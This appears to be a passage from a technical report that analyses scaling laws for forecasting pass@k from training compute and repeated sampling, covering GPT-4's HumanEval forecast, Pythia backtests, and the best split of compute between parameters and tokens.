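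Searching makes this worse, because picking the highest estimate tends to select models that the law overestimates. Both of Roberts and colleagues' laws overestimated the new models, one by 2.8% and the other by 8.4%. The advice to overtrain still held up when they compared the new models with compute-optimal ones.

### Prediction error and regret

Forecasts are usually judged by relative error, the gap between the estimate and the measured value divided by the measured value. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate it on −log pass@k, which can make a small error in pass@k look large when accuracy is high. If the forecast is 98% and the model reaches 99%, the relative error is about 100%, because the forecast −log pass@k is 0.020 and the measured value is 0.010. Errors on this scale are therefore not comparable with errors in percentage points.

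A choice calls for a different yardstick. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) defines regret as how much worse a method does than the best possible strategy in hindsight. For pass@k, that is

regret = f(best recipe) − f(chosen recipe),

where both recipes fit the same budgets. The formula uses the true f, so the law's own estimates don't enter into it except by determining the choice. In the example, law A has a regret of zero and law B has a regret of 12 points.

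If a law's forecasts are within ε of the true values for every candidate, the regret can't exceed 2ε, because the forecast can be at most ε too low for the best recipe and at most ε too high for the chosen one. This guarantee requires accurate forecasts for all the candidates, but a backtest typically checks only one model.

Regret is also much harder to measure, because it requires training the models that the developer would have rejected. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier researchers validated their decisions by training one impressive model, or by showing low prediction error on a few models. Neither method shows how the alternatives would have turned out, or how low the error has to be for the decision to be right.

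To find out, they trained 1,050 models on 25 different datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They then measured decision accuracy, which is how often the results from small models correctly identified the better of two datasets for a 1-billion-parameter model. Ranking the datasets by the scores of models of a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, got about 80% of the pairs right without forecasting the larger models' scores. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried did better for the same compute.

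This shortcut helps less when choosing between a large model and a small one, because model size is then part of the choice. Ranking options at one size also can't detect whether their curves cross at a larger size. A developer could use small models to rank ratios of tokens to parameters, but the winner would carry over only if the best ratio stays the same as compute grows. The test used mostly multiple-choice benchmarks and had one target model size and ratio, so its 80% figure doesn't transfer directly to pass@k.

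Decision accuracy penalizes confusing two nearly equal options as much as a serious mistake. Regret accounts for the size of the mistake, so small errors near the optimum add little to it. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) finds that, for a fixed training budget, regret grows roughly with the square of the error in log N, so halving a small error cuts regret to about a quarter.

In the earlier example, if 20 tokens per parameter is right and a developer uses 145, the model has about 2.7 times fewer parameters than it should. Under the law with both exponents at 0.35, this raises the removable error by only 6%. The loss is larger when measured in compute, because removable error falls so slowly with compute that an optimally split run could have reached the same result with 29% less.

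Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, measure regret in this way for real training data. They digitised the small runs that Meta published for Llama 3 and fitted them with two standard methods. One fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, and the other fits the whole loss surface. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the parabola method put the best number of tokens about 60% higher than the surface method did. If the surface fit is right, using the parabola method's token count would waste only 6.5% of the budget, though that is still about $1.4 million. The estimate is based on loss and doesn't account for sampling.

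A benchmark that is good for forecasting a model's score may be less good for choosing which model to train, and vice versa. For example, if every model gets a similar, stable score on a benchmark, the scores could be easy to forecast but useless for choosing between models. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured a benchmark's noise by how much a model's score moves between checkpoints late in training, and its signal by how widely different models' scores are spread. Decision accuracy correlated strongly with the ratio of signal to noise (R = 0.79) but not with either alone. The error of scaling-law forecasts correlated with the noise in the target model's score (R = 0.65).

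### Who needs which answer

Developers setting a training recipe mostly face the optimisation question. Lourie and colleagues argue that a researcher who wants to improve a model, rather than predict what it can do, can work with loss alone. They say that models trained on the same data with equal loss have about the same capabilities, so a design that reaches each loss with less compute also reaches each capability with less compute.

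That argument accounts for the compute used in training but not in repeated sampling. A small model and a large one with equal loss would have similar pass@k at equal k, but the large one would use much more compute per attempt. A developer who expects heavy sampling needs to know how much additional attempts improve pass@k and roughly how many attempts there will be. If the developer in the example trains the small model and users turn out to want a single quick answer, those users get 12% accuracy instead of 20%.

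Evaluators who want warning of a capability before a model exists need to predict how that particular model will perform. Someone else has already chosen its N and D, so learning that a different model would have been more efficient doesn't help them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) argues that having some idea of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval before training had finished, and hoped that registering forecasts before large training runs would become a common goal in the field. The report adds that predictable scaling is useful to developers because extensive tuning isn't feasible on a run of that size.

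Van Adrichem and colleagues also name both groups. They say laws for benchmark accuracy would let developers optimise their design decisions directly and would help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities.

Safety teams instead fix a level of pass@k and forecast the training compute needed to reach it. Inverting the scaling law this way magnifies its errors. If −log pass@k falls as C^(−0.25), with no irreducible term, a law that overestimates −log pass@k by 10% overestimates the compute needed by 46%, because 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46. Relative error penalizes equally large overestimates and underestimates equally, but for a warning, an overestimate is worse because the capability would arrive in a smaller model than expected.

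Safety teams also don't control k, the number of attempts. A developer can choose it to suit a budget, but someone trying to misuse a model can keep sampling for as long as they think it is worth the money. A forecast of pass@1 could miss this risk. In the example, the small model solves 12% of the problems at the first attempt and 85% within a thousand attempts.

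## Forecasting pass@k from training compute

When a developer trains a series of models in the same way, their success rates often improve smoothly with training compute. The developer can then fit a curve to the models trained with less compute and use it to forecast the success rate of a model trained with much more. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, and later researchers adapted its formula to repeated sampling.

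### The GPT-4 forecast

Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve problems from HumanEval in a single attempt. The prediction relied on smaller models, none of which had used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Their results approximately followed

average of −log p over the problems = A / C^α,

where p is the per-problem success probability, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. There is no irreducible term, although OpenAI's law for GPT-4's loss did have one.

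The formula can't be used if a small model never solves a problem, because the estimate of p is then zero and its logarithm is infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

The report plots the results for the third-easiest group, where GPT-4 landed very close to the fitted line. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The fitted law has no irreducible term, so it predicts success rates ever closer to 100%. A small rate of careless errors may have caused the miss, since it would show up first on the easiest problems. OpenAI notes that models sometimes get worse at an individual problem as they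 scale up, even though the average improves.

This is strong evidence in one respect, since OpenAI registered the predictions in advance and extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute. But the report gives no error figures, plots only one group of about 25 problems, and doesn't disclose how much compute GPT-4 used. The forecast also excluded the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, so it didn't predict GPT-4's overall score of 67%. Someone worried about new capabilities would most want to forecast performance on those problems.

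### The average of the logs and the log of the average

OpenAI took the logarithm of each problem's success rate and then averaged the logarithms. Later work on pass@k mostly averages the success rates first and then takes the logarithm, which can give very different results.

The three HumanEval problems from the first section have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average of these probabilities is 0.36, and its negative log is 1.03. The average of the three negative logs is 2.39, which corresponds to a success rate of 9%. Roberts and colleagues point out that, by Jensen's inequality, the average of the negative logs is an upper bound on the negative log of the average. The two are equal only if every problem has the same success probability.

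Converting a forecast of the average of log p into a forecast of pass@k therefore requires knowing how widely p varies across problems. On a benchmark where p follows the Beta(0.3, 2.7) distribution used earlier, pass@1 is 10%, but exponentiating the average of log p gives 1.2%. Sorting problems into groups by difficulty, as OpenAI did, makes the gap much smaller within each group. For two problems with success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, pass@1 is 50% and exponentiating the average of log p gives 49%.

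The measures also respond to different kinds of progress. If p for the hardest of the three problems falls from 0.005 to 0.0025, the average negative log rises by 0.23, while pass@1 falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The average log is therefore sensitive to progress on hard problems, but it is also very noisy there, and it is useless once the estimate of p for any problem is zero. The log of the average stays finite as long as the model occasionally solves at least one problem, so researchers can keep the hard problems in the benchmark. At k = 1, however, the easy problems largely determine the result.

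### A separate curve for each number of attempts

In their Pythia work, Schaeffer and colleagues took the log of the average and added an irreducible term:

−log pass@k = E₀(k) + C₀(k) / C^α(k).

E₀ is the irreducible term, C₀ sets the size of the reducible part, and α sets how fast that part falls as compute increases. All three have different values for each k.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested eight checkpoints of each size of Pythia model on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, sampling at a temperature of 1. They drew at least 2¹⁴ (16,384) answers per problem to estimate pass@10,000, then kept sampling until they had 10 correct answers or reached 2¹⁵ (32,768) attempts.

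Sampling on this scale is expensive, but the paper overestimates the cost. Its estimate for GSM8K is more than $112,000 because the calculation uses 320,000 answers per problem, ten times the number stated in the paper. With 32,000 answers per problem, the paper's timings give about 8,100 hours on an A100 GPU, which would cost about $11,000 at the lowest rental price it quotes.

The fitted constants changed a lot with k. On GSM8K, E₀ fell from about 2 at one attempt to roughly zero by 100 attempts, and α rose from 0.12 at one attempt to 0.38 at 10,000. The table also includes the values for MATH at 10,000 attempts and shows what each fit implies.

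| Benchmark and k | E₀ | Highest possible pass@k (e^−E₀) | α | Compute multiple that halves the removable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, k = 1 | about 2 | 13.5% | 0.12 | about 300 |
| GSM8K, k = 10,000 | about 0 | 100% | 0.38 | about 6 |
| MATH, k = 10,000 | about 0.45 | 64% | 0.58 | about 3 |

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that k is a lever that controls how performance scales with compute. That is a fair description of the fits, but some of the change is just arithmetic. As long as k × p is small for nearly every problem, pass@k is about k times pass@1, so

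−log pass@k ≈ −log pass@1 − log k.

Making k attempts lowers the whole curve by approximately log k without changing its shape. At first, lowering E₀ is enough to fit this shift, and α can stay the same. But E₀ can't go below zero, and a starting value of 2 reaches zero at about seven attempts, since log 7 ≈ 2. After that, fitting the lower curve requires changing C₀ and α. The log k approximation also stops working for the better models as k grows, because pass@k can't exceed 100%.

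To see how this affects the exponent, suppose that every problem has the same success probability, and that 100 times more compute raises it from 0.25% to 1.8%. Then −log pass@1 falls from 6 to 4, and −log pass@10 falls from 3.7 to 1.8. Both fall by about 2, which is a third of the starting value for pass@1 and half for pass@10. A power law without an irreducible term would therefore need an exponent of 0.09 to fit pass@1 and 0.16 to fit pass@10, although the underlying improvement is the same.

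A larger α at high k doesn't by itself show that training compute has become more valuable. The growth of C₀ by about four orders of magnitude is even weaker evidence of this. At around 10²⁰ FLOP, raising α from 0.12 to 0.38 multiplies C^α by about 10⁵, so C₀ has to grow by several orders of magnitude to keep C₀/C^α in a sensible range. Comparing the forecasts of pass@k is safer than comparing the constants.

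### GSM8K and MATH

The same caution applies to comparing benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from MATH that a harder benchmark has a larger irreducible term, and that it has a steeper power law at high k because there is more room for improvement.

The steeper power law applies only to the part of −log pass@k above E₀. Suppose a model has a certain pass@10,000 and the developer trains a successor with ten times the compute. The fitted constants imply these results:

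| Pass@10,000 before | After, on GSM8K | After, on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 33% |
| 15% | 45% | 44% |
| 40% | 68% | 56% |
| 60% | 81% | 63% |

When pass@10,000 is very low, it improves slightly faster on MATH than on GSM8K. Above about 15%, it improves faster on GSM8K despite the smaller exponent, because the MATH curve is approaching its ceiling of 64%.

The two constants are also hard to estimate separately. If the fitted floor is a little too high, the fitted α will tend to be too large as well, because the curve has to drop towards the floor faster. The high exponent and high irreducible term for MATH may therefore partly reflect a single error.

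E₀ depends on the models as well as the benchmark. Brown and colleagues measured a pass@10,000 of 98.44% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, far above the 64% ceiling. If the fit estimated it correctly, E₀ describes how hard MATH is for models trained like Pythia.

### How well the law predicted the largest model

Schaeffer and colleagues backtested the law. Their target was the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model at the end of training, which had used 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. They set a limit on compute, fitted the law to all the checkpoints below it, and compared the prediction for the target with its measured −log pass@k. They then repeated this with higher and higher limits to see how close the limit had to be to the target's compute for an accurate prediction.

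Forecasts of pass@1 and pass@100 became reliable once the fit included a checkpoint trained with at least about 1% of the target model's compute. Their relative error then levelled off at about 10%. Forecasts of pass@10,000 required a checkpoint with at least about 3% of the target's compute, and their error levelled off somewhere below 100%. When all the checkpoints were below these thresholds, the errors were larger and the fitted constants were unstable.

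These percentages are relative errors in −log pass@k, not in pass@k itself. If the true pass@k is Q and the relative error is ε, the forecast pass@k is Q^(1+ε) when −log pass@k is overestimated and Q^(1−ε) when it is underestimated.

| True pass@k | Forecast with a 10% error | Forecast with a 100% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% or 3.0% | 0.04% or 100% |
| 20% | 17% or 23% | 4% or 100% |
| 50% | 47% or 54% | 25% or 100% |
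| 95% | 94.5% or 95.5% | 90% or 100% |
| 99% | 98.9% or 99.1% | 98% or 100% |

A 10% error is small in percentage points at every pass rate, but when the true pass rate is 2%, the forecast could be 1.5 times the true rate. An error near 100% would make a forecast worthless at low pass rates but only slightly wrong at 99%. This matters for the results at 10,000 attempts, where the best Pythia models solve nearly all of the 128 GSM8K problems and misjudging a single problem can change the relative error a lot.

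A simple baseline for judging a 10% error is to guess that the target will do no better than the best model already trained. Suppose the target's pass@1 is 2%. According to the fitted GSM8K curve, a model with a hundredth of the compute would have a pass@1 of about 0.5%, and one with a tenth of the compute about 1.1%. Guessing no improvement would then give relative errors of about 36% and 16%. The scaling law is clearly better than this guess across two orders of magnitude of compute, but only slightly better across one, because pass@1 improves so slowly in this family.

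OpenAI's forecast covered three orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe the compute law as brittle by comparison. Several differences in method may explain this. OpenAI dropped the problems that its small models couldn't solve and forecast groups of similar difficulty separately. It also estimated two constants instead of three, and used models trained for the purpose, while the Pythia study relied mostly on checkpoints from partway through training. Schaeffer and colleagues say that future work should find out which ways of selecting and grouping problems help most.

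Another weakness is that the law predicts the same pass@k for any two models trained with the same compute. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia after 3 billion tokens and the 410-million-parameter one after 88 billion tokens have both used about 2.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A law with separate terms for parameters and tokens fits the lower-compute models more closely, but it didn't predict the target much better.

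On MATH, α stabilized with models that used three orders of magnitude less training compute than the target. Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why it was more stable there. A stable exponent doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, since the fit could converge to the wrong curve. The rule of two orders of magnitude comes from repeated predictions of a single model, so it may not hold in general.

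### What a ceiling of 13.5% means

The GSM8K fit for a single attempt has E₀ ≈ 2, which implies that pass@1 would not exceed e^−2 = 13.5% however much compute went into training. For a Pythia model with a pass@1 of 2%, the law forecasts 3.2% with ten times the training compute and 5.9% with a thousand times.

Language models in general have no such limit. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, although OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in its pretraining data. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. One of them, with 13.4 billion parameters, is a closer comparison because it used 2.15 × 10²² FLOP, almost exactly as much as the largest Pythia. The paper's error figures for GSM8K imply that this model and others trained with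 roughly similar compute averaged around 58%.

The training data probably explain much of the difference. Apple's mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. Krajewski and colleagues trained another series of models on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, and those models performed at chance level on mathematics and code. A scaling law fitted to the C4 series would not have shown what the same compute could achieve with other data.

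Krajewski and colleagues also tried adding an irreducible term to their own law. The fitted ceiling was 100% for GSM8K and 51% for WebQS, a question-answering benchmark. They considered the 51% unlikely to be correct because the scores used in the fit were all far from perfect. The Pythia fit for pass@1 has the same problem, since its 13.5% ceiling is extrapolated from models that solve very few problems. That ceiling may be wrong even for models trained exactly like Pythia.

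The most serious limitation of the Pythia study is that it relies on one model family, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of compute differ substantially on tasks such as reasoning and answering questions in specialised fields. A developer who wants to forecast a new model therefore needs models trained with the same recipe and less compute, so an outsider who knows only how much compute a competitor is using can't make the same forecast.

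### One law for compute and attempts

A separate curve for each k also forecasts only that k, so the curve for pass@100 can't be used to forecast pass@200. Because the curves are fitted independently, they could cross outside the range of the data, which would wrongly imply that pass@k can fall as k rises.

Krajewski and colleagues combine scaling with training compute and scaling with attempts, but most researchers still study the two separately. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, has one law for how accuracy on a benchmark grows with training compute and another for how pass@k grows with attempts.

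They start with a single attempt. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fit

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

directly to benchmark scores. This is like OpenAI's formula, except that it uses the log of the average. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the law to models with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted models with up to 6.7 times the compute. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 points on GSM8K.

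The more common method first predicts loss from compute, then predicts accuracy from loss. In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison, its average error was about three times that of the direct power law. They attribute this to errors in the first stage growing in the second. A more flexible direct formula, with six constants instead of two, also did slightly worse than the power law on average, and its error on GSM8K was 8.1 points.

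These errors are not directly comparable with the 10% from the Pythia backtest, because Krajewski and colleagues calculate relative error on accuracy itself, while Schaeffer and colleagues calculate it on a −log scale. The 9.7% error for GSM8K, at a score of about 58%, would be roughly 18% on the −log scale. On that scale, the GSM8K forecasts look worse than the Pythia ones, even though they extrapolated over a much shorter distance. But a 10% error on the −log scale can be a much larger error in proportion to the pass rate. At a pass rate of 2%, it could mean forecasting 3.0%, which is 50% too high, whereas the GSM8K error is only 5.6 points on a score of 58%.

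To include repeated sampling, Krajewski and colleagues looked at HumanEval results for different values of k. For a given training budget, −log pass@k was close to a power law in k, as Brown and colleagues had found for other models. The exponent was larger for models with more training compute. This led to the formula

−log pass@k = A / (C^α × k^(δ + η log C)),

written here with this report's letters for the exponents and η for the interaction between compute and attempts. When η is positive, better-trained models gain more from each doubling of k on this scale. The formula also works the other way round. Since k^(η log C) equals C^(η log k), the exponent on compute is α + η log k, so it rises with the number of attempts.

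In the Pythia results, the exponent on compute rose with k on GSM8K, and the exponent on k was higher for the largest model than for the smallest on MATH. The combined law treats these patterns as a single effect, described by one constant. It needs four constants in total to cover every combination of compute and k, whereas the method of Schaeffer and colleagues needs three for each value of k.

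Krajewski and colleagues fitted this law to HumanEval results from models trained with less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, using at most 32 attempts per problem. The average error was 1.1 percentage points on these results and 2.8 points, or 7.9% of the measured pass rate, on held-out results. This is encouraging for a formula with so few constants, but the test covered only one programming benchmark and models trained with at most about six times the compute limit used for fitting.

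The theoretical case for the formula is weaker. Krajewski and colleagues motivate it with the inequality

pass@k ≥ kp × e^(−kp),

which holds for a single problem with success probability p. They then treat the right-hand side as an approximation of pass@k. This is reasonable while kp is small, but not for larger values. With p = 0.1 and k = 100, the right-hand side is about 0.0005, whereas the true pass@100 is over 0.9999. The argument also gives every problem the same p, although it is the spread of p that produces a power law in k. Krajewski and colleagues themselves describe their laws as empirical and say that the connection to the mix of easy and hard problems remains open.

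The combined law also has no irreducible term, so it implies that pass@k approaches 100% as either compute or attempts increase. This may matter little over the tested range, but at very large k, a few problems with faulty tests or wrong reference answers could make the forecasts too high.

Krajewski and colleagues found that all their laws extrapolated reliably only above a minimum amount of compute, which varied by task. Below it, the fits were fragile, as the Pythia fits were when the lower-compute models were too far from the target. The researchers therefore recommend that anyone publishing a forecast state the compute threshold used. They also note that their laws come without prediction intervals, so a forecast is a single number with no indication of its likely error.

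## The best split of training compute at a fixed number of attempts

The compute law doesn't account for how compute is split, so it can't help a developer choose between a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a law with separate terms for parameters and tokens to the same Pythia checkpoints. They mainly used it for forecasting, but it also gives a rule for choosing the split.

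### Separate terms for parameters and tokens

For each number of attempts k, the law is

−log pass@k = E₀(k) + N₀(k)/N^β + D₀(k)/D^γ.

This is the Chinchilla law with −log pass@k in place of loss. N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants that set the size of the two terms, and β and γ also take different values for each k. This law has five constants for each k, compared with three in the compute law.

On GSM8K, the new law fitted the checkpoints more closely than the compute law at every k. E₀ fell from 3.87 at one attempt to zero by about 300 attempts. However, the checkpoints with the most compute were comparatively far from the fitted curves, so the curves may extrapolate poorly.

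The backtest on the 12-billion-parameter model showed no clear gain over the compute law. The error was slightly lower for small k, but this advantage disappeared for larger k. Forecasts became reliable once the fit included a checkpoint within about 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target's compute. On MATH, β was stable across three orders of magnitude of compute but γ was stable across only one, which makes choosing a model harder because the best split depends on both.

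### Deriving the best split

Fix k and the training compute C = 6ND, and write A and B for N₀(k) and D₀(k). E₀ is the same for every model, so the best model is the one that minimises

A/N^β + B/D^γ.

With C fixed, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The change lowers the first term by about β% and raises the second by about γ%. As with the Chinchilla law, the best split is where these two effects cancel:

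βA/N^β = γB/D^γ.

For any smooth scaling law, 1% more parameters helps as much as 1% more data at the best split. *Skaling* uses this fact to find the best ratio of tokens to parameters from measured losses, without assuming a formula.

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N* = (βA/γB)^(1/(β+γ)) × (C/6)^(γ/(β+γ)),

D* = (γB/βA)^(1/(β+γ)) × (C/6)^(β/(β+γ)).

If β and γ are equal, N* and D* both grow as the square root of compute. If β is larger, the parameter term shrinks faster with N than the token term does with D, so most additional compute should go towards tokens.

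Putting N* and D* back into the law makes both terms fall at the same rate, and the result is

−log pass@k = E₀(k) + C₀/C^α, with α = βγ/(β+γ).

The exponent in this compute law is easier to understand as 1/α = 1/β + 1/γ. Halving both terms takes 2^(1/β) times the parameters and 2^(1/γ) times the tokens, which multiplies compute by the product of those two factors. With β = γ = 0.3, that means about ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens and a hundred times the compute.

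The connection also shows up in a plot of −log pass@k against training compute, with one curve for each model size. Each curve falls and then flattens out at E₀ + A/N^β, because more tokens can't make up for too few parameters. The compute law traces the lower envelope of these curves, which is the lowest value any of them reaches at each level of compute.

When β = γ, the constant C₀ is 2√(AB) × 6^(β/2). We can check this using the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Here the product is AB/(ND)^β, which is fixed once C is fixed. The paper's appendix gives the correct general formula, but its remark on this special case has a stray factor of 1/β. With β = 0.3, that factor would more than triple the removable error, but it doesn't affect α or the best split.

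### What a wrong split costs

Let r be the model's size divided by the best size, r = N/N*. Since compute is fixed, D = D*/r. At the best split, the parameter term makes up γ/(β+γ) of the removable error and the token term makes up β/(β+γ). Changing the size multiplies the first by r^(−β) and the second by r^γ, so the whole removable error grows by a factor of

Φ(r) = [γr^(−β) + βr^γ] / (β+γ).

Schaeffer and colleagues call this the misallocation penalty. It equals 1 at r = 1 and is larger everywhere else.

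Suppose β = γ = 0.3 and the model is a tenth of the best size. Then Φ = (10^0.3 + 10^(−0.3))/2 ≈ 1.25. An optimally split run would reach the same pass@k with a fraction Φ^(−1/α) of the compute, which is 1.25^(−6.67), or about 23%. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes. It assumes that the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, that the best model reaches a pass@k of 50%, and that E₀ = 0.

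| Model size relative to the best | Tokens per parameter | Φ | Compute an optimal run would need | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 100% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 80 | 1.02 | 87% | 49% |
| 1/3 | 180 | 1.05 | 70% | 48% |
| 1/10 | 2,000 | 1.25 | 23% | 42% |
| 1/100 | 200,000 | 2.12 | 0.7% | 23% |

Small departures from the best split waste little compute because the gain from one resource nearly cancels the loss from the other. Near the optimum, Φ ≈ 1 + (βγ/2)(log r)², and the share of compute wasted is about (β+γ)/2 × (log r)². With exponents of 0.3, a model has to be about 19 times too small to lose one order of magnitude of effective compute, although Schaeffer and colleagues write that departures from the best split rapidly reduce it by orders of magnitude.

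The second column changes much faster than the first because making the model ten times smaller also means training it on ten times as many tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues describe r as the inverse of the overtraining multiplier in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). But that multiplier is D/N, which is 1/r² times its best value, not 1/r times. A reader who confuses the two would greatly overestimate the penalty for overtraining.

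Two studies suggest that the optimum is fairly flat in practice, although neither is about pass@k. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on written descriptions of molecules. At every budget from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using 20 tokens per parameter gave a loss within 1% of the fitted optimum. For networks that grow during training, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that reusing a single ratio changed the compute needed by less than about 5%.

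A fixed ratio can still waste a lot of compute over a long enough range, because the best ratio changes as compute grows if β and γ differ. With a fixed ratio, the removable error eventually falls with an exponent of only min(β, γ)/2. For β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, that exponent is 0.10, compared with 0.13 when the ratio is adjusted to stay optimal, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the compute instead of about 180 times.

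The penalty applies only to the removable error. Czech and colleagues point out that at very large budgets almost all of the loss is irreducible, so every split does about equally well. But for pass@k at large k on GSM8K, the fitted E₀ is zero, so the penalty applies to all of −log pass@k.

### Whether the best split depends on k

Since the law has different constants for each k, the best model for a single attempt could differ from the best for 10,000. Such a difference would be suspect, because Lourie and colleagues argue that models with equal loss have roughly equal pass@k. If their pass@k is equal, −log pass@k is an increasing function of loss at every k. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* proves that applying any increasing function to A/N^β + B/D^γ leaves the best split unchanged, so the split that minimises loss would be best for any number of attempts.

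The same argument applies to wasted compute. If a model with a bad split has the same loss as an optimal model trained with 23% of the compute, the two should have the same pass@1 and the same pass@10,000. But the GSM8K fits don't seem to follow this pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report β and γ, but if the two were equal, the compute law's α of 0.12 at one attempt and 0.38 at 10,000 would imply that both are 0.24 at one attempt and 0.76 at 10,000. A model ten times too small would then match the pass@1 of an optimal model trained with 30% of its compute, and the pass@10,000 of one trained with 6%.

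Either pass@k depends on something other than loss, or the fitted exponents are misleading. The second seems likely to explain at least part of the gap. While success is rare, more attempts lower the whole curve by the same amount, so the best model stays the same. But as with the compute law, that shift alone can change the fitted constants, which determine N* and D*.

### Two irreducible terms that should be equal

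The derivation requires the compute law and the parameters-and-tokens law to have the same irreducible term. In the paper's own fits for GSM8K at one attempt, however, the term is about 2 in the compute law and 3.87 in the parameters-and-tokens law. These values limit pass@1 to 13.5% and 2.1% respectively, so the two ceilings differ by a factor of more than six.

One reason is that the compute law describes the lower envelope, which only models with the best split reach, and most Pythia models are far from that split. Every Pythia size was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is 25 tokens per parameter for the 12-billion-parameter model and about 21,000 for the 14-million-parameter one. Schaeffer and colleagues note that without the best split, −log pass@k is generally not a single power law in compute.

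It is less obvious whether this should raise or lower the irreducible term. If the fit used only finished models, D would be the same for all of them, and the compute law would absorb the constant B/D^γ into its irreducible term. That would make the term too high, but the compute law's irreducible term is the lower of the two.

The intermediate checkpoints could explain the direction of the gap. At moderate compute, they include small models trained for a long time and large models that have barely started training, and many of these split compute badly between model size and training data. At the highest compute, the only checkpoints come from the largest model near the end of its training, where its split is close to the usual rule of thumb. The average penalty for a bad split therefore shrinks towards the end of the curve. In a fit that uses only compute, this can look like a curve that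 is still falling steeply, which lowers the estimated irreducible term. The published figures aren't enough to show how much of the gap this explains.

The higher value may be wrong too. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the irreducible term is the hardest constant to estimate, because that requires runs in which all the resources are large at once. Very few Pythia checkpoints have both many parameters and many training tokens, and the parameters-and-tokens law fits those checkpoints comparatively badly. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that a fitted irreducible error doesn't measure the real one, because the data don't determine it separately from the shape of the curve.

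Fits to loss have the same problem, even though the data are much better. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla runs, and searched for laws that fit each set at least as well as the law found by the standard procedure. They extrapolated these laws to 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic laws differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had stopped short of the best fit. But on synthetic data, even two laws within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75.

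E₀ doesn't appear in the formulas for N* and D*, but an error in it usually comes with errors in the exponents, which do.

### Measuring regret on the Chinchilla runs

Testing a law's choices requires comparing them with runs that weren't used to fit it. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* does this for loss, using 245 Chinchilla runs, which are well suited to the test because they range from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* checked 24 published sets of runs, and the Chinchilla runs were among the 11 whose ratios varied enough to separate the effects of parameters and tokens.

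The study fitted its laws to the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters and held out the 24 larger ones. It tried a power law on all the smaller runs, the same law fitted without the runs whose loss was above 3.15, and a more flexible surface, quadratic in log N and log D. It then sorted the runs into bins by compute and used each law to pick a run from each of the top four bins. Regret is how much higher the chosen run's loss was than the lowest in its bin, averaged over the four bins.

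One way to pick a run from a bin was to calculate N* and take the run that best matched it. The other was to predict the loss of every run in the bin and take the run with the lowest predicted loss.

| Fitted to | Error on larger models | Exponent of N* in C | Regret, matching N* | Regret, lowest predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, power law | 1.92% | 0.67 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| Smaller models, power law without high-loss runs | 1.34% | 0.56 | 0.039 | 0.014 |
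| Smaller models, quadratic surface without high-loss runs | 0.79% | 0.53 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| Models of all sizes (reference) | – | 0.48 | 0.035 | 0.000 |

The quadratic surface gave the best forecasts of loss, but choosing by its N* led to nearly twice the regret of the trimmed power law, even though the quadratic surface's exponent was closer to the reference. N* also depends on the constant that multiplies the power of C, so an accurate exponent doesn't guarantee a good choice. The quadratic surface did best when the choice was instead the run with the lowest predicted loss.

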